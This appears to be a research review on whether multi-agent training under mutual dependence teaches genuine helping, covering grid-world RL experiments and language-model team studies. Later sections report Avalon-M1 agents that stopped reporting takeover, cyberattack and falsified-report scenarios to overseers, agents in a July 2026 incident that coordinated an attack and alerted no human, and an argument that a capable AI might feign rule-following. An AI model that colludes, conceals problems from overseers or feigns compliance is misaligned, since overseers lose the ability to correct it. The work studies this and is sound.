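Researchers should report help given when the partner needed it separately from help given when it did not. In Yoshida and Man's food-sharing world, a coupled Possessor that cannot see its Partner's energy does best by passing food every second step. Each pass keeps the Partner fed through the following step, so the Partner can be hungry only when the next pass is due. This Possessor therefore passes food on 100 per cent of the steps where the Partner is hungry, as does a Possessor that can see the Partner's energy. But it also passes food on about 47 per cent of the steps where the Partner is fed, which the Possessor that can see never does. In the test above, measuring how often an agent helps a partner that doesn't need it would reveal which agent always helps.

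The delay before a rescue needs a clear starting point. Sanyal counts from the start of the partner's distress to the first transfer, and records the length of the episode if no transfer occurs. That works when every run has the same outcome, as his did. When outcomes differ, averaging the delays would make a few refusals look like general slowness, so it's better to report the share of partners never rescued and the delay for the rest. In Frog and Toad, one should also count from the step when the leader runs out of free space, because a selfish leader would tend to help near that point, while one that cared enough about its partner would help before it.

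The last figure is how much the helper gave up. Sanyal takes the difference between the actor's energy at the start and its lowest energy during the episode. This includes energy the actor would have used anyway, so an agent that never helped could still show a loss. Comparing the run with a matching one without help avoids this problem. By that measure, the rescue in his corridor reduced the actor's final energy by 0.14. In a game with points, researchers should measure lost points as well, because a leader stuck at the edge of the window can give up a unit of energy without losing a hop.

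## What happens when the dependence is loosened or the world is larger

Neither Wyrick nor Yoshida and Man trained agents to help under one rule and then changed the rule. If somebody did, the result would depend largely on whether the agents could observe the change and whether they kept learning after it.

Suppose a player trains in the stall model at D = 1, and the programmer then sets D to 0, so that the player loses nothing while its partner is down. If the player's weights stay fixed and nothing it observes reveals D, it will keep helping indefinitely, because its inputs look the same as before. If it keeps learning, the habit wears off. Let the player keep an estimate of how much more reward a rescue brings than doing nothing, and let each rescue move that estimate a tenth of the way towards the true figure. (This calculation and the others below are this reference's own unless they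 name a source.) With γ = 0.95 and q = 0.1, the estimate settles at 5.9 − c during training. Once D is 0, a rescue brings only −c, so after n more rescues the estimate is

−c + 5.9 × 0.9ⁿ.

The player stops helping when a rescue's value to it falls below 0, which takes 11 rescues if c is 2 and about 30 if c is 0.25. Helping therefore lasts longer when it takes less from the helper. A player that gives its partner's reward a weight of w = 0.5 never stops in either case, because a rescue is still worth 2.9 − c to it.

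Continued rescues after the dependence has ended are weak evidence of concern, because the player may not have learned yet that it has ended. A player that can observe D, and has trained on many values of it, could stop rescuing at the first stall.

### A language model trained on shared rewards

Language-model agents can read the rules before they play, so researchers can change a game without retraining the agents. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams, then tested it on games it had not trained on. In each team, a "CEO" agent receives a task and can hire up to eight specialists, all running on the same weights. They share files and a message board and work under a time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five during training. The 147 training environments include software projects, scientific problems and betting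 simulations.

The reward is mainly the team's total. Training reinforces or discourages everything the agents wrote according to that total, without estimating each agent's contribution. Each agent's objective therefore gives a teammate's reward the same weight as its own, which corresponds to a coupling weight of 1.

Over 200 training steps, the share of team runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10 per cent to about 60. The runs also became two and a half times as long, which left more time for an offer, but at a constant chance per hour this would have raised the share only to about 23 per cent. An offer takes little from the agent that makes it, so the figure is weaker evidence about help in the sense used here.

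The test games asked agents to give up more:

| Game | Measure | Result over training |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods: agents pay into a common fund | Share of their money paid in | 49% at step 50, 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150, 51% at step 200 |
| Public goods with punishment | Share of their money paid in | 94–97% throughout |
| Stag hunt: a safe "hare", or a "stag" that needs six of eight hunters | Share choosing stag | Fell from 98% to 56% |
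| Commons: agents fish from a shared stock | Catch requested, relative to the sustainable quota | 1.00–1.06 throughout |
| Rival teams: agents divide tokens among several uses | Share spent against the other team | 56% at step 50, about 2% at steps 150–165, 10–12% at steps 180–200 |
| Self-sacrifice: two of a crew of eight must leave and die so that the air lasts | Deaths beyond the two needed, per run | 0.73 at step 50, 0.20 at step 200 |

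Zarov and colleagues conclude that cooperation holds when somebody enforces it or when it benefits agents within the episode, and declines when it depends on trust. The two public goods games fit this well, since they differ only in whether agents can punish each other. The stag hunt also fits, because agents rarely gave selfish reasons for choosing the hare but wrote increasingly about the risk that too few others would join the hunt.

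If the agents had chosen independently at the final rate of 56 per cent, six or more of the eight would have picked the stag in about 24 per cent of rounds. But groups coordinated in about 49 per cent of rounds, so agents in the same group tended to choose alike. Some groups kept hunting the stag while others gave up, as one would expect if each agent was responding to what it had seen the others do.

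The self-sacrifice game fits the conclusion less well. Nobody enforces the crew's lottery, and those who leave gain nothing, yet enough agents left in all 270 runs up to step 190. At step 200 the lottery failed in 2 of 30 runs. In those two runs, most of the agents drawn by lot declined to go, nobody else volunteered, and the air ran out, which is the worst outcome of a volunteer's dilemma. Contributions to the common fund also ended about where they had been at step 50, so only the stag hunt shows a steady decline.

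These results are evidence against the hope that training on shared rewards teaches an agent to value everyone's payoff equally. Such an agent would have paid all its money into the common fund, with or without punishment. But Zarov and colleagues did not train a matching model on individual rewards, so they can't say whether the shared reward caused any of the changes.

The results apply only loosely to small networks in grid worlds. Avalon-M1 had learned from human writing before it worked in a team, and it could infer from a description that punishment was possible. A network trained on Frog and Toad cannot play a stag hunt, and it can respond to a change in the rules only if the change alters its inputs or its later training. Both cases show that rewarding agents for a joint result can produce a great deal of helping without making them help in every setting.

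### Trade without a stall

Small networks can also learn to give things to one another without a rule that stops all of them at once. *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023) introduces the Trading Game, a grid world with fruit in the left-hand corners and greens in the right-hand ones. An agent earns 0.1 per step if it eats only one kind of food and 1 if it eats both. Four agents forage during the day. At night they lose up to 10 points per step for standing in the dark, so they gather around a campfire in the middle. They have no "trade" action and can only pick up food or put down half a unit at a time.

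The agents, trained with PPO, soon learned when to forage and when to return to the fire, but they went about 45,000 training iterations without trading there. When exchange appeared, it grew to about nine units of each food over three nights. Half a unit lasts for five steps, so an agent that gives it away eventually loses about 0.5 points, while receiving half a unit of the food it lacks gains it about 5. An agent would score even higher if it took its partner's food and gave nothing.

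The agents learned to guard against this. Each put its food down at a distance from its partner and crossed over only once the partner had put something down too. Garbus and Pollack took control of one agent in each pair and made it either take back its own offer or grab its partner's. The partner withdrew its food in time in every pair. Agents from outside the pair were more successful and took at least one item from seven of the eight pairs.

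One of the five main trials went differently from the others. Two agents shared a patch of fruit, and one of them, orange, stood to be left out of the trading. A third agent, pink, put down some greens for orange, then traded with the other fruit gatherer while orange went to collect them. When Garbus and Pollack stopped pink from leaving the greens, orange got in the way of the trade. They compare this to *tolerated theft*, an explanation of food sharing in which an animal lets others take food because it would lose more by defending the food than the food is worth. Pink's gift counts as help because it benefits orange and leaves pink with less, but pink is in effect giving orange the greens in exchange for staying away.

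The Trading Game doesn't enforce interdependence, since an agent can keep eating no matter what happens to the others. Agents still need one another because of the darkness, since an agent that gathers both foods has to stay out for part of the night. When Garbus and Pollack cut the maximum darkness penalty from 10 points to 3, agents gathered more for themselves and traded less. They also earned less in total, because many got stuck in a routine of looking after themselves. With no penalty, agents sometimes dropped food they would never have eaten but got almost nothing in return.

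Loosening the dependence therefore reduced exchange, but perhaps not only because agents needed each other less. Garbus and Pollack put more weight on the long idle nights, which repeatedly brought the same agents together until they discovered trading by chance. The smaller penalty reduced both the need for a partner and the time spent near one. To separate these effects, an experiment could remove the darkness and put a barrier between the two foods, so that agents would still need each other but could move apart. If trade still failed to appear, the idle nights would be the better explanation.

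### A partner whose goal is hidden

It is easy for a helper to tell what a partner low on energy needs, because more energy is nearly always better for it. In *ColorGrid* (2025), the helper has to work out its partner's goal. A leader and a follower move around a 32 by 32 grid scattered with blocks in three colours. Collecting a block of the goal colour earns both agents a point, and collecting one of either other colour loses them a point. Only the leader knows the goal colour, which has about a 2 per cent chance of changing at each step. The follower can learn it only by watching what the leader collects.

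Followers trained with PPO learned very little of this. With the rewards just described, the follower avoided every block. When the goal colour earned 4 points instead of 1, it collected every block. The follower often picked the right colour only when the goal colour earned 2 points, and it still made mistakes.

The rewards explain this pattern. A follower that gains R for a block of the right colour and loses 1 for a wrong one should take a block when its chance of being right exceeds 1 / (R + 1). That threshold is a half for R = 1, a third for R = 2 and a fifth for R = 4. A follower that ignores the leader is right a third of the time, so it does best to take nothing at R = 1 and everything at R = 4. At R = 2, both policies earn zero on average, so the follower has more opportunity to learn that the leader's choices are useful.

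A hand-written follower that went for whatever colour the leader had last collected did much better than any of the trained ones, so the information needed was available. When the goal has a 2 per cent chance of changing at each step, the leader's last block remains more likely than not to match the current goal for about 33 steps, which makes copying worthwhile even at R = 1. The trained followers did worse because guesses lose points on average early in training, and a follower stops guessing before it has learned how the leader's choices relate to the goal.

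Followers did about as badly when the goal never changed, so changing goals were only part of the difficulty. Most of these comparisons rest on a single training run, so small differences mean little. The broad result matches the laser worlds, where agents also settled for a safe policy. It also limits what one can infer from an agent that revives a depleted partner, because that agent has learned to restore one visible quantity and may be useless to a partner that wants something else.

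### False alarms and other partners

Few toy worlds seem to let a partner pretend that it needs help. In Frog and Toad, pretending would rarely benefit Toad. A unit of energy is worth about a quarter of a point, so a healthy Toad that stood still for one turn to attract a gift of 2 units would give up a 1-point hop for energy worth about half a point. Toad would lose still more if Frog waited until it reached the edge of the window. The scrolling rule that makes Frog help also makes Toad lose points by standing still.

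A partner that loses nothing by waiting has more reason to exaggerate its need. In Yoshida and Man's food-sharing world, a coupled Possessor that can see its Partner's energy should pass food about once every eleven steps. If the Partner could choose what to display and always looked hungry, then with w = 0.5 the Possessor should pass food whenever it was itself well fed, about ten steps in eleven, and would go hungry roughly ten times as often. Yoshida and Man fixed the link between energy and expression, so their Partners could not learn to do this.

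The false offers in the Trading Game are the nearest tested case. Agents there protected themselves by waiting to see whether their partner would put something down first. A helper can't do this during a stall, because a depleted partner has nothing to put down.

An agent that can leave its partner has another defence but less reason to help. With D = 1 and γ = 0.95, the limit on c was 19 for a partner that can never recover alone. If the agent could find an equally good partner in three steps, the limit would fall to 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³, or about 2.7. A rescue with c = 5 would no longer be worthwhile, and the partner would be left depleted. *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* gives a matching result in its title: choice encourages people to return favours that others can see, but weakens help that rests on a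 stake in the partner.

Being able to choose partners can protect weaker agents too. *Avoiding the bullies: The resilience of cooperation among unequals* (2021) simulates individuals that learn from past payoffs both whom to visit and how to behave in a conflict. A setting between 0 and 1 fixes how unequal they are, and at 1 the higher-ranking individual can always take the largest payoff. An individual that keeps losing to a bully can visit somebody else, and the paper reports that cooperation is resilient among unequals.

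Agents that could trade with several partners do not always learn to do so. When Garbus and Pollack kept each agent's usual trading partner away from the fire, some agents traded almost as much with a member of the other pair, while others traded nothing. All the agents had spent every night of training within a few cells of one another, but many had learned to trade with only one partner.

### Cooperation that spreads by argument

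Agents that can talk may pick up helping behavior from one another. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used the Red-Black Game, in which two teams of five language-model agents each discuss and vote on whether to cooperate. Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one team defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Whatever the other team does, cooperating lowers a team's own score by 3 and raises the other's by 9, so it counts as help by the definition used here. In three of the ten rounds, the points are multiplied by 3, 5 and 10.

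Hsing and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on the reasoning and speeches of a more cooperative model. They put this "seed" in a team with four unmodified copies of the small model. In scenarios the seed had not trained on, cooperation rose from 24.8 to 62.2 per cent of rounds. When the seed could announce its vote but not give reasons, cooperation rose to 38 per cent. Its arguments therefore account for about 24 points of the rise, and its vote and recommendation for about 13.

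The gains were uneven when Hsing and colleagues reran two of those scenarios with different team sizes. In teams of five, one seed raised cooperation from 38 to 80 per cent in the scenario about sharing computer chips, but only from 32 to 36 per cent in the one about a trade war. In teams of ten, one seed brought cooperation to at least 98 per cent in both.

Cooperation spread much less when agents met in pairs. Hsing and colleagues also used Sugarscape, a simulated grid where 100 agents need both sugar and spice to live and must usually trade for one of them. Unmodified agents completed 34.8 per cent of trades with each other when no seeds were present and 38.2 per cent when half the population were seeds. Late in the simulation the difference was larger, 17.9 against 55.3 per cent, but most of the gain appeared only when half the agents were already cooperative. A speech to a team reaches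 everyone at once, while in Sugarscape many agents had several bad trades before they met a seed.

Hsing and colleagues also replaced the seeds with unmodified agents in Red-Black teams that had settled into cooperation. Cooperation fell from 100 to 82.5 per cent in teams that lost three seeds, and from 92.6 to 64.3 per cent in teams that lost one, but stayed far above the usual 24.8 per cent in both. However, the researchers picked teams that were already cooperating well, and the new members could see the results of earlier rounds, so part of the remaining cooperation may have been a sensible response to a record of cooperation.

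Bad habits also spread. A seed agent trained on arguments for defection cut cooperation among unmodified agents built on a different model from 62 to 13 per cent.

### Unequal partners and outsiders

Frog and Toad have the same abilities and need each other equally. Other designs drop this symmetry. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) has language models trade coloured chips to cross a board. On some boards both players need a trade, and on others neither does. On a third kind, one player can finish alone, but the other needs at least one of the first player's chips. Comparing the boards where both need a trade with those where only one does would show how much of the stronger player's help depends on its own need. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) builds inequality into grid worlds for small learning agents, where some agents earn 0.5 per item and others 1.5,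 or where one agent can zap rivals over a wider area.

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), language-model agents draw on a shared resource that they can exhaust. The survival rate fell by 34.5 per cent when one agent had moderately more power than the rest and by 87.3 per cent in the most unequal condition. Dominant agents usually overused the resource far more than their subordinates did. Unequal power did not always have these effects, however. Groups of GPT-4o agents survived in 86.7 per cent of the unequal runs, and in one condition a dominant Gemini agent showed so much restraint that the average gap between leaders and subordinates nearly closed.

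D covers only what an agent loses to a depleted partner. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a measure that applies while both are healthy, which is how much a partner can lower an agent's return by changing one action. In Frog and Toad, a Toad that refuses to hop for one turn lowers the return of a leader at the edge by 1 point. In the laser worlds, a single step out of a beam can eliminate nearly all the remaining reward. The paper's method trains agents to limit this power, partly to protect a team from a faulty or hostile member. Enforced interdependence increases this power, because the rule that gives each agent a reason to help also lets each one halt the other.

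A two-player world has no outsiders, so it can't show whether partners help each other at somebody else's expense. The pairs in the Trading Game managed by keeping their distance from other agents or, in pink's case, buying one off. Avalon-M1's agents became less hostile to a rival team during training, but they kept most of the tokens this saved for themselves or gave them to their own side. A fund that would have benefited all eight players never received more than 1 per cent.

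Members of a group may also stop telling outsiders about problems. Zarov and colleagues put Avalon-M1's agents in situations where they could seize control from human supervisors, join a cyberattack or approve a falsified safety report. The agents almost always refused, but reporting fell in all three tests. In the takeover test, every run at step 50 included a report to an independent inspector, but at most 7 per cent did from step 100 on. In the cyberattack test, the share of runs in which an agent told the people in charge fell from 77 per cent to zero. Reporting of the falsified document later largely recovered. Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting fell because training had never rewarded agents for contacting anyone outside the team, though their experiments do not isolate the cause.

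Cooperation among agents can serve bad ends. In July 2026, AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated in an attack, and none alerted a human. Some commentators speculate that training on group rewards taught the agents to sacrifice their own scores for the group, while others suspect that the agents were following instructions they found in their environment. Both explanations are guesses, since outsiders cannot inspect the agents' training.

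### Whether concern can outlast need

Wyrick hopes dependence can do more than make agents useful to each other. An AI system far more capable than its supervisors, Wyrick argues, might only pretend to follow rules imposed from outside. Wyrick would therefore like the motive to help to be part of the network, in circuits that treat another's distress like the system's own, and expects dependence to foster such circuits.

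This view has some merit. Training rewards behaviour, and an agent trained only at D = 1 has no chance to learn the difference between "help when the partner is down" and "help when the partner is down and this hurts me". If it learns the simpler rule, it can keep helping when it no longer depends on its partner, just as many people keep habits of courtesy they first learned to avoid being scolded.

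Hsing and colleagues provide the best evidence that a trained disposition can withstand a contrary incentive. They told 100 fine-tuned agents and 100 unmodified agents in Sugarscape to exploit others. The fine-tuned agents completed 91.5 per cent of their trades, and the unmodified agents completed 21.6 per cent. This disposition came from the fine-tuning rather than from dependence. Hsing and colleagues chose training examples for their principled reasons and threw out those that argued from retaliation or from results alone. Wyrick's proposal relies instead on a world that gives agents such instrumental reasons to cooperate.

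An instrumental helper stops helping once it no longer needs the other party. In the stall model with γ = 0.95 and q = 0.1, a selfish agent that gives up 2 units of reward to help does so only while its dependence, D, is above about 0.34. It would carry out every rescue as D fell from 1 to 0.35 and none once D reached 0.33, so someone watching it gradually become more self-sufficient would see no decline in its helping before it stopped.

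This matters for AI because the dependence is likely to be unequal and to change. A system that needs people for electricity, repairs or information may find other sources as it grows more capable, while people come to rely on it more. Agents in the Trading Game showed the same process on a small scale, trading less once they could more easily gather both foods themselves. More capable agents should also be better at noticing that D has changed, so they would be less likely to keep up a habit out of ignorance.

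One reply is to make the need permanent. Wyrick cites Man and Damasio, who propose machines that must keep a "virtual body" within safe limits and so have something to lose. If only people could supply what such a machine needed, it would always have a reason to keep them well, but only well enough to keep supplying it. Similarly, a selfish Possessor with a reason to keep its Partner alive would still let it go hungry. The machine would also have a strong reason to find another supplier.

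Empathy without need also has problems, which Wyrick acknowledges in his review of the psychology. Feeling another's distress can tempt people to turn away, and it can lead them to favour their own group. A network that did develop the circuits Wyrick is looking for might have both problems.

The two sides disagree about whether training under dependence leaves an agent with a coupling weight above zero that nobody programmed. An experiment could test this by training some networks to rescue their partners at D = 1 and others at D = 0, with the second group receiving a direct bonus for each rescue that makes rescuing equally worthwhile. Both groups would then continue training with neither dependence nor bonus. At c = 0.25, a simple selfish learner like the one described above would stop helping after about 30 rescues, whichever way it had learned. If the networks trained under dependence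 kept helping for much longer than the others, that would be the first direct support for Wyrick's hope.
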